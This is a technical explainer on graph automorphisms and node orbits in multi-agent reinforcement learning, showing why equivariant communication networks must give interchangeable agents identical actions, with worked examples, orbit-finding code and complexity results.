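# Graph automorphisms, node orbits and why equivariant networks treat interchangeable agents alike

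## Teams of agents as graphs, and what an equivariant network is

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles, characters in a game) learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, often for a shared reward. Designers commonly give every agent a copy of the same neural network. Suppose two identical drones have to search an empty field, and the sensible plan is for one to go east and the other west. Neither has a position sensor, and both cameras show the same grass. The network therefore gives both drones the same pair of scores for east and west, and both fly in the same direction. Radio contact does not help, because each drone uses the same network to compute its message from the same picture, so the messages are identical and the drones remain alike. Further training does not help either, because both drones receive the same new weights.

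The cause is a symmetry, since swapping the two drones changes nothing about the situation. Such symmetries are harder to see in a team of ten where each agent has radio contact with only some of the others. We can find them by representing the team as a graph. Agents that can trade places without changing the graph form a set called an orbit. The usual communication networks give every agent in an orbit the same output. The definitions below make this precise.

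### The team as a labelled graph

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. In a team's communication graph, each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that exchange messages. The edges can change as the agents move, as in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018), where an agent's neighbours are the agents within communication range or view. Each node is labelled with its agent's observation, meaning what the agent perceives at one moment. If the agent has a memory, the label can also include its contents.

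A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observation and incoming messages into an action. A shared policy is one network, with one set of weights, that every agent uses. With greedy actions, each agent takes the action with the highest score. With sampled actions, the network outputs a probability for each action, and each agent draws an action at random according to those probabilities. If the network gives both drones the same scores, they never part under greedy actions. If they sample instead, each drawing separately with probability $p$ of going east, they part with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

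### How messages travel

Most networks that work on graphs are message-passing networks, a form that Gilmer and colleagues set out in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017). Each node holds a state, which is a list of numbers that starts out as the node's observation, and updates it over several rounds. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write one round like this:

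$$v_i^{m+1} = f_{\text{update}}\big(v_i^m,\; f_{\text{aggr}}(\{\!\{v_j^m : j \in N(i)\}\!\}),\; f_{\text{read}}(\{\!\{v_j^m : j \in V\}\!\})\big)$$

Here $v_i^m$ is the state of node $i$ after $m$ rounds, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours and $V$ is the set of all nodes. The double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count.

The function $f_{\text{update}}$, usually a small neural network, computes a node's new state from three inputs. The first is the node's own current state. The second is a summary of its neighbours' states, computed by $f_{\text{aggr}}$, which must give the same result whatever order the states arrive in. A sum, an average or a maximum meets this requirement. The third is a summary of the whole team's states, which $f_{\text{read}}$ computes in the same way. This input is optional, and a designer would include it only where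 some channel reaches every agent.

Information travels one edge per round, so after three rounds an agent's state can depend on agents three edges away, even if it has radio contact only with its immediate neighbours. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) gives the example of predators hunting a stationary prey. The predator that finds the prey sends the prey's position to its neighbours, and in the next round they pass it on to predators outside the first one's range.

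All nodes use the same three functions, and none of these functions takes the node's index $i$ as an input. The index only marks whose state the formula computes. An agent's index can affect its output only if the designer includes it in the agent's observation.

### Invariance and equivariance

A computer stores a graph as a list of nodes and a table of edges, so each node gets a number from its place in the list. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, points out that this order is arbitrary, since the nodes themselves have none. A sensible function on graphs should therefore respond predictably when the nodes are renumbered.

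Let $G$ be a labelled graph and $\sigma$ a renumbering of its nodes. Write $\sigma \cdot G$ for the same graph with the new numbers, each node keeping its edges and its label. A function $f$ that returns one result for the whole graph is invariant if

$$f(\sigma \cdot G) = f(G)$$

for every graph and every renumbering. A function that returns one result per node is permutation-equivariant if

$$f(\sigma \cdot G) = \sigma \cdot f(G),$$

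where $\sigma$ on the right moves each node's result to that node's new place in the list. Which property a designer needs depends on the output. The solubility of a molecule, an example from *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), should be invariant, since it does not depend on the order in which a chemist lists the atoms. An estimate of a team's total future reward should be invariant for the same reason. Actions belong to individual agents, so a team's policy should be equivariant.

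For example, three agents stand in a line, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, and each exchanges messages with the agents next to it. Their observations are 2, 5 and 7. Let $f$ give each agent the sum of its neighbours' observations. The left and right agents each have only the middle agent as a neighbour, so they both get 5. The middle agent gets 2 + 7 = 9, so $f(G) = (5, 9, 5)$.

If we renumber the agents so that the middle one becomes 1, the right one 2 and the left one 3, the observations in the new order are 5, 7 and 2. Agent 1 has both others as neighbours, and each of them has only agent 1. Applying $f$ to the renumbered graph gives agent 1 the sum 7 + 2 = 9 and the other two 5 each, so $f(\sigma \cdot G) = (9, 5, 5)$. The right-hand side of the formula moves each of the old results (5, 9, 5) to its agent's new place. The middle agent's 9 comes first, followed by the right and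 left agents' 5s, which also gives (9, 5, 5). The two sides agree for the other renumberings too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

By contrast, a function that gives each agent the observation of its lowest-numbered neighbour is not equivariant. The middle agent gets 2 from its left neighbour under the old numbering and 7 from its right neighbour under the new one, even though no agent has moved or observed anything new.

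Message-passing networks pass the test for the same reason the sum does. Veličković notes that a layer is equivariant if the function at each node ignores the order of its neighbours. Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025) add, in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that stacking equivariant layers gives an equivariant network. This property comes from the architecture, so it holds for any weights, before or after training.

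An equivariant network can give agents different outputs when their inputs differ, and designers often make sure the inputs do differ. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, tested CommNet, an equivariant network, on a game in which five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, must each pull a different one of five levers. Each agent observed only its own identity number, and these different labels let CommNet send the agents to different levers. After reinforcement learning, the agents pulled 94 per cent of the maximum number of distinct levers. The same network with communication switched off managed 59 per cent, below the roughly 67 per cent that five agents would average by pulling levers at random.

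### Why designers want equivariance

The most visible gain from equivariance is in the number of weights. An ordinary network that controls a whole team takes all the observations joined end to end and returns all the actions, so its input and output grow with the team. Xu and colleagues compared such a network with an equivariant one of the same depth and width on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. For four agents, the ordinary network had 10,900 weights and the equivariant one slightly more, 11,650. For eight agents, the ordinary network had 23,720 and the equivariant one 13,190. The equivariant policy also earned a higher reward at every team size they tried.

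Building in the symmetry reduces the training data needed as well as the number of weights. Eight agents can be numbered in 40,320 ways, and a network without the symmetry built in has to learn from experience that all these numberings describe the same situation. Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues (2025) write in *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a symmetric policy needs fewer samples because it learns one response for each class of equivalent situations.

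Sukhbaatar and colleagues have a comparison that bears on this. Up to ten cars at a time cross a simulated four-way junction, each choosing at every step whether to advance or brake, and a run of 40 steps counts as a failure if any two collide. With the simplest type of module, CommNet failed in 2.2 per cent of runs. A fully connected network, in which the order of the agents has to stay fixed, failed in 12.5 per cent, and independent controllers without communication in 20.6 per cent. The two communicating networks differ in more than their treatment of order, so the whole gap cannot go down to equivariance. (These cars, too, had unique identity numbers in their observations.)

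Designers also want to change the size of a team without retraining it. CommNet averages the messages, so the same weights work for three agents or thirty. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) tested the general idea by copying one of a four-agent team's four learned policies into every agent and running teams of three, four and five with no further training. The copies came close to the performance of teams trained at their own size, although the five-agent comparison team had trained for 50,000 episodes and the copied policy for only 30,000. The copies acted differently from one another only because their inputs differed.

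Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that in games with a common reward, agents with shared weights learn faster but are less likely to develop different behaviours. The two drones are the extreme case because they cannot behave differently at all.

### The Graph Decision Network

Morris and colleagues were the first to study this in learning agents as a question about what a team can compute, rather than as a remark about training. They describe the whole team as a single network, called a Graph Decision Network, that operates on one graph.

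At each time step, a message-passing network runs on the communication graph, with each node labelled by its agent's observation. Each node's final state then goes into the agent's actor network, which produces action scores or probabilities. If all the agents share one actor network, it is one more message-passing layer, whose update uses the node's own state and ignores its neighbours. The team's whole computation, from observations to actions, is then a single message-passing network with an output at every node.

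Choosing a joint action is therefore the same problem as labelling the nodes of a graph, where the correct labels are the outputs that together earn the most reward. If the policy samples its actions, each label is a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Agents learn from rewards and never see correct labels, but Morris and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect what the network can express, because if no setting of the weights produces the right labels, no training method will find one. The framework also covers agents of different types and agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, because an agent's type and its network's state can be included in its observation.

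Treating a team of agents as a graph lets us apply a large body of existing theory. Researchers on graph networks had already worked out much of what message passing can and cannot distinguish, and all of those limits apply to teams of agents. The drone example shows one of them. Morris and colleagues' simplest example is two agents that have identical observations but must take opposite actions, and they then test a four-drone search in simulation. More recently, in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) use orbits to sort agents into types by the symmetry of the task, which they distinguish from the equivariance of any chosen policy.

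Whether a communication method fits the framework depends mainly on how an agent combines its messages. CommNet fits because it averages them. TarMAC (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) also fits, although its agents weight incoming messages unequally. Each message carries a short vector describing its intended receiver. The receiver compares this with a vector computed from its own state, and a closer match gives the message a larger weight in the sum. The weight depends on the message's content, not on its order, so shuffling the messages doesn't change the sum. DGN (Jiang and colleagues) uses the same kind of weighted sum over nearby agents. It estimates the future reward of each action, and Morris and colleagues could run it only with greedy action selection.

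BiCNet, introduced by Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, falls outside this framework. It connects the agents through a recurrent network that runs along the team in a fixed order, once in each direction, so an agent's state depends on its position in that order. ATOC, which also combines messages with a recurrent network, falls outside the framework for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues criticize BiCNet because, they say, the order of the inputs severely affects its performance and running in both directions only reduces the effect. Peng and colleagues chose the fixed order deliberately to make communication less than fully symmetric, because a fixed order gives agents roles and helps them choose between equally good joint actions. If two drones are identical, the first and second in the order end up in different states, so one can fly east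 and the other west even when both choose actions greedily.

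## How to find the orbits of a communication graph

The two drones over the empty field are interchangeable because swapping them leaves the radio link and both camera pictures as they were. Any renumbering of the agents with this property is an automorphism. If $x_v$ is the observation of agent $v$, a renumbering $\sigma$ has to meet two conditions:

- agents $u$ and $v$ exchange messages if and only if $\sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(v)$ do;
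- $x_{\sigma(v)} = x_v$ for every agent $v$.

In the notation of the previous section, this means $\sigma \cdot G = G$.

Definitions in graph theory often contain only the first condition, that the renumbering preserves links, because the nodes there carry no labels. Pearce-Crump and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Graph Automorphism Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, write this condition as $PA = AP$. Here $A$ is a matrix with a 1 in row $u$, column $v$ if those two agents exchange messages and a 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the matrix that carries out the renumbering. For a team we also need $Px = x$, where $x$ is the list of observations. For example, flipping the line of three agents with observations 2, 5 and 7 preserves both links but swaps the 2 and the 7, so it is not an automorphism. If messages travel only one way along a link, an automorphism must also preserve the direction.

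Leaving every agent in place is an automorphism. Undoing an automorphism gives another one, and so does applying two in a row. A set of operations with these properties is a group, so the automorphisms of $G$ form its automorphism group, $\mathrm{Aut}(G)$.

The orbit of an agent is the set of all agents that automorphisms can map it to, including itself. Every agent belongs to exactly one orbit, because two orbits that share an agent are the same set. To see why, suppose agent $c$ is in the orbits of both $a$ and $b$. Then some automorphism $\alpha$ maps $a$ to $c$, and some automorphism $\beta$ maps $b$ to $c$. Applying $\alpha$ and then the inverse of $\beta$ maps $a$ to $b$. A further automorphism can map $b$ to any agent in its orbit, so $a$'s orbit contains all of $b$'s. The same argument with $a$ and $b$ exchanged shows that $b$'s orbit contains all of $a$'s, so the two orbits are equal.

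### Stars, rings, lines and complete graphs

Assume first that all the agents have the same observation, so that only the links matter.

In a star with four leaves, each leaf exchanges messages only with the hub. The hub has four neighbours and each leaf has one, so every automorphism keeps the hub in place. The leaves can go in any order, so there are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ automorphisms. The hub forms one orbit and the four leaves form the other.

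An automorphism of a ring of six agents, numbered clockwise, can send agent 1 to any of six places. Agent 2 must then land on one side of agent 1 or the other, which determines where everyone else goes. The ring therefore has $6 \times 2 = 12$ automorphisms, six rotations and six flips. Rotating by one place carries each agent to the next, so there is a single orbit. If messages travel only clockwise, the flips are no longer automorphisms because they reverse the arrows, but the six rotations still keep all the agents in one orbit.

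A line of four agents, numbered 1 to 4 in order, has two automorphisms. One leaves every agent in place, and the other reverses the line, swapping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The orbits are therefore $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Swapping only 1 and 4 is not an automorphism, because it would turn the link between 1 and 2 into a link between 4 and 2, which does not exist.

In a complete graph, every agent exchanges messages with every other. With four agents, all 24 renumberings are automorphisms and there is one orbit. The star also has 24 automorphisms but two orbits, so the size of the group does not determine the orbits. We can still use it to check a count made by hand, because the size of any agent's orbit times the number of automorphisms that leave that agent in place equals the size of the group. A leaf of the star gives $4 \times 6$, the hub gives $1 \times 24$, and an agent in the ring gives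 $6 \times 2$.

Pearce-Crump and Knottenbelt also point out that a graph has the same automorphisms as its complement, the graph that links exactly the pairs of nodes the original does not. The complement of a complete graph has no links, so four agents with identical observations have the same 24 symmetries whether they all communicate with one another or none of them do.

A graph with only one orbit, such as a ring or a complete graph, is called vertex-transitive. A graph can have more than one orbit even if every agent has the same number of neighbours. For example, suppose seven agents form a triangle and a square with no link between them. Each agent has two neighbours, but no automorphism maps an agent in the triangle to one in the square, because it would have to map the whole triangle onto the square, and the triangle has three agents while the square has four.

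If agent 1 in the ring of six sees a target that the others do not, an automorphism must also keep agent 1 in place. Only two of the ring's automorphisms do this, the one that changes nothing and the flip that swaps 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. The orbits are then $\{1\}$, $\{4\}$, $\{2,6\}$ and $\{3,5\}$. Agent 4 has observed nothing new, but it is now alone in its orbit because it is the only agent three links away from agent 1.

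If agents 1 and 4 both see the target, there are four automorphisms, and the orbits are $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,3,5,6\}$. If agents 1, 2 and 4 see it, the only automorphism is the identity. Agents 1 and 2 are one link apart, 2 and 4 are two apart, and 1 and 4 are three apart. Automorphisms preserve these distances, so they cannot exchange any of the three agents, and no flip or nontrivial rotation keeps all three in place. Each of the six agents is therefore in its own orbit, although the team has only two different observations.

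Adding observations to the graph can only remove automorphisms. The orbits apply to a single moment, since links and observations change as the agents move. The start of an episode is a good time to check first, because the agents' memories are empty and their sensors often give the same readings.

### Finding orbits by hand

The method has two steps. The first separates agents by comparing properties that every automorphism preserves, such as an agent's observation, its number of neighbours, its neighbours' observations, the number of triangles it belongs to, or its distance from an agent already known to be alone in its orbit. Agents that differ in such a property are in different orbits, but agents that agree on every property we have tried may also be in different orbits, because an untried property might separate them.

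The second step merges agents into orbits. To merge two agents, we have to find an automorphism that maps one to the other. We are finished when every pair is either separated or merged.

Suppose a base station exchanges messages with two squad leaders, L and M. Leader L also talks to scouts a and b, and leader M to scouts c and d. All seven agents have the same observation. The base station has two neighbours, each leader has three and each scout has one, so there are at least three orbits. Swapping a with b, swapping c with d, and exchanging the whole squads (L with M, a with c, b with d) are all automorphisms. Combining them can map any scout to any other and L to M, so there are exactly three orbits. The automorphism group has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ members.

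Suppose scout a now sees a target. It is alone in its orbit, so we can sort the others by their distance from it. L is one link away, b and the base station are two, M is three, and c and d are four. Scout b has one neighbour and the base station has two, so they are in different orbits. Only c and d still share an orbit, because swapping them changes nothing. The observation has increased the number of orbits from three to six.

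For small graphs, a computer can try every renumbering of the nodes. Hasan, Chung and Hayes (2017), in *Graphettes*, needed the orbits of every graph with up to eight nodes for a catalogue of the small patterns that occur in biological networks. Their program applies each renumbering to the table of links and keeps those that leave it unchanged, which are the automorphisms. It then splits each automorphism into cycles, the sets of nodes that a node passes through when the automorphism is applied repeatedly. All the nodes in a cycle are in the same orbit. For example, an automorphism that sends 0 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 back to 0, swaps 4 with 5 and leaves 3 alone has the cycles $\{0,1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4,5\}$.

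To merge the cycles, the program first marks each node with its own number. It then takes the cycles one by one and replaces all the marks in each cycle with the smallest of them. Nodes that end with the same mark form an orbit. One pass is enough only because the program has every automorphism. Given only a swap of 2 and 3 followed by a swap of 1 and 2, it would leave nodes 1 and 2 with mark 1 but node 3 with mark 2. With a partial list of automorphisms, the program would need to repeat the pass until no mark changes.

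Ten nodes have about 3.6 million renumberings and twelve have about 479 million, so checking them all soon becomes slow. Hasan and colleagues save time by skipping any renumbering that sends a node to one with a different number of neighbours. Their program found the automorphisms of all graphs with up to eight nodes in seconds. For a team, we can also skip any renumbering that sends an agent to one with a different observation.

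### Finding orbits with software

For larger teams there are free programs, among them nauty, Traces, bliss and saucy. They take a graph and a colouring of its nodes, and they look only for automorphisms that preserve the colours. We can pass in the observations by giving two agents the same colour exactly when they have the same observation. In pynauty, a Python interface to nauty, the ring of six with one agent that sees a target looks like this:

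```
from pynauty import Graph, autgrp

ring = Graph(6,
    adjacency_dict={0: [1], 1: [2], 2: [3],
                    3: [4], 4: [5], 5: [0]},
    vertex_coloring=[{0}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}])

generators, size, exponent, orbits, count = autgrp(ring)
```

The program numbers nodes from zero, so node 0 is the agent with the target. The variable `orbits` is `[0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1]`, and nodes with the same entry share an orbit. The number of orbits, `count`, is 4. The number of automorphisms is `size` times ten to the power `exponent`, which gives 2 here. Without the colouring, the graph is a plain ring with 12 automorphisms and one orbit.

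The program returns generators, a few automorphisms that can be combined to produce all the others, instead of a full list. A rotation and a flip generate all the automorphisms of the ring, and a graph with $n$ nodes never needs more than $n-1$ generators, even when the full group has $n!$ members.

Sensor readings are rarely identical to the last digit, so the designer has to decide which observations get the same colour. Requiring exact equality finds the ties that no choice of weights can break. Rounding positions to the nearest metre also groups similar agents that a network could in principle separate, but only by amplifying a small difference. If the links carry labels, such as high and low bandwidth, we can put an extra node in the middle of each link and colour it by the link's label.

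These programs avoid trying every renumbering by alternating two operations. The first, colour refinement, repeatedly splits nodes by the colours of their neighbours. Used alone, it is a fast approximation that can give nodes in different orbits the same colour. When refinement produces no more splits, the program picks a node that still shares its colour with another, gives it a new colour, and refines again. In the bare ring, recolouring agent 1 splits the others into $\{2,6\}$, $\{3,5\}$ and $\{4\}$. Recolouring agent 2 as well gives every agent a different colour.

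The program then goes back and makes a different choice, such as agent 6 instead of agent 2. If the two sequences of choices lead to the same table of links, matching the agents by their position in the two final orders gives an automorphism, here the flip. The ring has $6 \times 2 = 12$ such sequences, one per automorphism. The program uses the automorphisms it has already found to skip most of the remaining sequences.

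Saucy handles some graphs with millions of nodes in seconds. A team of a few hundred agents gives a much smaller graph, so a designer can run the check on every step of a recorded episode.

### How hard the problem is

Babai (2018), in *Permutation groups and Graph Isomorphism*, calls finding orbits equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. The argument is short in both directions.

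Suppose we have a program that finds orbits and want to know whether two graphs are isomorphic. If each graph is in one piece, we can place them side by side and treat them as a single graph. An automorphism that carries a node of the first into the second has to bring everything connected to it along, so the graphs are isomorphic exactly when some orbit contains nodes from both. (If a graph is in several pieces, adding a node to each graph that is joined to all its others solves the problem.)

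We can use an isomorphism test to find out whether agents $u$ and $v$ share an orbit. We make two copies of the team's graph and give $u$ a special label in one copy and $v$ the same label in the other. The agents share an orbit exactly when the labelled copies are isomorphic. Repeating this for every pair finds all the orbits.

No known algorithm for graph isomorphism always runs in polynomial time, meaning in at most $n^c$ steps for some fixed $c$, and nobody has proved the problem NP-complete. For three decades the best bound on the running time for general graphs was $\exp(O(\sqrt{n \log n}))$, due to Eugene Luks in 1983. Babai's *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015) lowered it to $\exp((\log n)^{O(1)})$, and Harald Helfgott's later analysis of the corrected algorithm gave a bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$.

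*Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, November 2026) proves the best current bound, $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. This equals $\exp(O((\log n)^2))$, which cuts the exponent from the cube of the logarithm to its square. The algorithm also returns generators for the automorphism group, and the orbits follow directly from these. An earlier preprint by Du stated the same bound, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz give an infinite family of graphs on which one of its tests fails.

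Their result for graphs with few links per node matters more for teams. If no agent has more than $d$ neighbours, the bound is $n^{O(\log d)}$, which is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $d$. Radio range and bandwidth often limit the number of neighbours regardless of team size. Luks had already found a polynomial algorithm for each fixed $d$, but its exponent grew in proportion to $d$.

These bounds are all for worst-case graphs. Programs like nauty also have bad cases. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz cite a proof by Neuen and Schweitzer that a broad class of methods based on refining and recolouring needs exponential time on some graphs. Such graphs have to be built deliberately, and a designer is unlikely to arrange robots that way by accident.

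### When to expect symmetry

A graph is asymmetric if its only automorphism is the one that changes nothing, so every node is its own orbit. Apart from a single node, the smallest asymmetric graphs have six nodes. One of them is a triangle with one extra agent attached to one corner and a chain of two attached to another. We can check this by separating the agents as before. Two agents have a single neighbour, but only one of those neighbours is in the triangle. One corner of the triangle has a chain attached, one has a single agent and one has nothing. The chain's inner agent differs from the corners because it is not in a triangle.

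Any team of two to five agents with identical observations therefore has at least one tie, however the designer connects it. Hasan and colleagues list the number of different graphs of each size together with the total number of orbits in them, and dividing one by the other shows how quickly symmetry fades as graphs grow:

| Nodes | Different graphs | Orbits in all of them | Average orbits per graph |
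|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 156 | 544 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 12,346 | 79,264 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 12,005,168 | 113,743,760 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 165,091,172,592 | 1,956,363,435,360 | 11.9 |

An average graph with four nodes has fewer than two orbits, while one with twelve nodes has nearly twelve.

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in *Asymmetric Graphs* (1963) that this trend continues, with the share of graphs that have any symmetry approaching zero as the graphs grow. To see roughly why, suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of $n$ agents is linked. Two given agents can swap places while the others stay fixed only if they have the same links to all $n-2$ others, which has probability $2^{-(n-2)}$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of swappable pairs is about 0.18 for ten agents and 0.0007 for twenty. Automorphisms that move more agents must preserve more links, and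 in large graphs they are even rarer.

The coin tosses link each agent to about half the team, but a sparse random graph behaves differently. If each of twenty agents has two neighbours on average, about 2.4 agents are expected to have none. Two agents with the same observation can always trade places if both are isolated or if their only neighbour is the same third agent.

Engineers seldom connect teams at random, and the layouts they choose tend to be highly symmetric. A ring of a hundred agents is a single orbit, and so is a team in which everyone broadcasts to everyone. A star has two orbits whatever its size. A ten-by-ten square grid with links between neighbours has only eight automorphisms, the rotations and reflections of a square. Its hundred agents fall into 15 orbits of at most eight agents each. A designer might join opposite edges of the grid so that no agent sits on a border,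 and this puts all hundred agents into one orbit.

Networks that nobody laid out as a whole fall between random graphs and engineered ones in symmetry. In *How Symmetric Are Real-World Graphs?* (2018), Fabian Ball and Andreas Geyer-Schulz examined more than 1,500 graphs from an online repository and found that over 70 per cent had at least one non-trivial automorphism, regardless of size. A single pair of interchangeable nodes is enough for a graph to count, so the figure doesn't show how many nodes are interchangeable. The graphs also had no observations on their nodes, and a team whose agents see different things will have fewer interchangeable agents than its links alone suggest.

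## Why agents in the same orbit always get the same output

Let $G$ be a team's labelled graph, and let $f$ be a permutation-equivariant function with one output per agent. If an automorphism $\sigma$ of $G$ carries agent $u$ to agent $v$, then $f(G)_u = f(G)_v$. The proof takes one line:

$$f(G)_v = f(\sigma \cdot G)_{\sigma(u)} = \big(\sigma \cdot f(G)\big)_{\sigma(u)} = f(G)_u$$

The first step holds because $v = \sigma(u)$ and because $\sigma$ is an automorphism, so $\sigma \cdot G$ is the same graph as $G$. The second step is the definition of equivariance. The third holds because $\sigma$ moves the output of $u$ to position $\sigma(u)$.

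In the example of the two drones over the empty field, $\sigma$ swaps the drones. Suppose a network sent drone 1 east and drone 2 west. If we swap the drones' numbers, equivariance requires the outputs to swap too, so the network must now send drone 1 west and drone 2 east. But swapping the numbers leaves the input unchanged, and a function cannot return two different outputs for the same input.

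The same argument works for symmetries other than renumberings. In *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) state Curie's principle, the general rule that an equivariant map preserves every symmetry of its input. They study networks whose output has more symmetry than their input. For example, five points spaced evenly around a centre look different after a small turn, but a network with only coarse directional features gives both versions the same description. Likewise, every equivariant network must give agents in the same orbit the same output, and a particular architecture may also give the same output to agents in different orbits.

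### The same result, layer by layer

Message-passing networks are equivariant, so the theorem applies to them. Tracing the states round by round shows how agents in the same orbit keep equal states as they exchange messages.

Four agents stand in a ring, numbered in order, and each exchanges messages with the two next to it. Agents 1 and 2 see a target and have observation 1, while agents 3 and 4 have observation 0. The flip that swaps 1 with 2 and also 3 with 4 is an automorphism, so the orbits are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. In each round, let every agent's new state be twice its own state plus the sum of its neighbours' states:

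| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The agents in each pair still have equal states under other weights. For example, if each agent's new state is five times its own state minus three times the sum of its neighbours' states, the states are 2, 2, −3, −3 after one round and 13, 13, −12, −12 after two.

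In round 2, agent 1 hears from agents 2 and 4, and agent 2 hears from agents 1 and 3. They get the same sum only because agents 3 and 4 are also tied. The general proof therefore has to keep track of the whole team. Suppose that after $m$ rounds every agent $i$ has the same state as agent $\sigma(i)$. This is true at the start, because an automorphism preserves observations. It also preserves links, so the neighbours of $\sigma(i)$ are exactly the agents $\sigma(j)$ for $j$ in $N(i)$, and

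$$\{\!\{v^m_k : k \in N(\sigma(i))\}\!\} = \{\!\{v^m_{\sigma(j)} : j \in N(i)\}\!\} = \{\!\{v^m_j : j \in N(i)\}\!\}.$$

Agents $i$ and $\sigma(i)$ thus have the same state, receive the same multiset of messages and share the same summary of the whole team. These are the three inputs to $f_{\text{update}}$, so the two agents still have equal states after round $m+1$.

A similar argument applies from one time step to the next. When agents choose actions greedily, tied agents take the same action and store the same memory. If their surroundings then respond to them in the same way, the new labelled graph keeps the old symmetry and the agents stay tied. The tie ends when something outside the network affects them differently, for instance when one drone reaches the edge of the field first.

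### Equivariance forces no other ties

Conversely, for any two orbits, some equivariant function gives their agents different outputs. To build one, fix a labelled graph $G$ and an agent $u$ in it. For any labelled graph $H$ and any node $w$ of $H$, let $g(H)_w = 1$ if some renumbering turns $G$ into $H$ and carries $u$ to $w$, and let $g(H)_w = 0$ otherwise.

If a renumbering $\alpha$ turns $G$ into $H$ and carries $u$ to $w$, then applying $\sigma$ after $\alpha$ turns $G$ into $\sigma \cdot H$ and carries $u$ to $\sigma(w)$. Conversely, applying $\sigma^{-1}$ after a renumbering that turns $G$ into $\sigma \cdot H$ and carries $u$ to $\sigma(w)$ gives one that turns $G$ into $H$ and carries $u$ to $w$. So $g(\sigma \cdot H)_{\sigma(w)} = g(H)_w$ for all $H$, $w$ and $\sigma$, which means $g$ is equivariant. The renumberings that turn $G$ into itself are its automorphisms, so on $G$ the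 function gives 1 to the agents in $u$'s orbit and 0 to everyone else.

Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2024), in *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, use a function that gives each node a value identifying its orbit. The value stays the same however we renumber the graph's nodes. If we then use a lookup table to assign an action to each value, we can produce any joint action that gives agents in the same orbit the same action.

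When all seven agents in the previous section's team (a base station, two squad leaders and four scouts) observe the same thing, the team has three orbits. If each agent has five actions, there are $5^7 = 78{,}125$ joint actions. An equivariant network with greedy actions can choose only $5^3 = 125$ of them, because agents in the same orbit take the same action.

The function $g$ exists, but computing it requires a graph isomorphism test, which an ordinary message-passing network cannot always carry out. According to *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026), symmetry determines which inputs a network must treat alike, but not whether a given architecture can tell the others apart.

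### Why every agent's observation has to match

For two agents to be in the same orbit, an automorphism must map one to the other while preserving every agent's observation, not only theirs. Suppose four agents stand in a line with observations 0, 1, 0 and 0. Flipping the line exchanges agents 1 and 4, which both observe 0, but it also exchanges agents 2 and 3, whose observations differ. The flip is therefore not an automorphism of the labelled graph, and an equivariant network can give agents 1 and 4 different outputs. For example, summing each agent's neighbours' observations is equivariant, and it gives agent 1 an output of 1 and agent 4 an output of 0.

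Theorem 1 in Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) omits this condition. It requires that an automorphism of the communication graph carries one agent to the other and that the two agents have the same observation, but it doesn't restrict the other agents' observations. In the line of four, the two agents meet both requirements but their outputs differ, so the theorem is false as stated.

If the theorem's graph already has the observations on its nodes, as in the paper's earlier definition, the theorem is true and the condition on the two observations is redundant. But the proof in the appendix doesn't fit this reading. It starts from a graph $G$ without observations, adds them to form a second graph $G'$, and assumes that the automorphism of $G$ is also an automorphism of $G'$, which is false in the line of four.

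The proof has another fault, which would remain even if all the observations were equal. It replaces the automorphism with the permutation that swaps the two agents and leaves the others in place, and it treats this swap as an automorphism. In a ring of four agents with identical observations, agents 1 and 2 share an orbit because a rotation carries 1 to 2. But swapping only those two turns the link between 2 and 3 into a link between 1 and 3, which does not exist. The swap is therefore not an automorphism, so the proof fails for this ring, although its conclusion still holds.

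Swapping two agents and leaving the rest in place is an automorphism exactly when the two have the same observation and the same neighbours, not counting each other. The neighbour condition holds for two leaves of a star, opposite agents in a ring of four and any two agents in a complete graph. Because the other agents stay in place, their observations don't matter, and Theorem 1 is correct for pairs that meet both conditions. CommNet and TarMAC, two of the methods that the 2022 paper tests, use a complete graph by default, and in that graph two agents with the same observation always get the same output.

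The mistake matters for teams with limited radio range, because a designer who applied the 2022 wording to a line or a grid would wrongly conclude that some agents are tied, and might add identifiers the team does not need. It does not affect the paper's four other theorems, whose proofs do not use this one.

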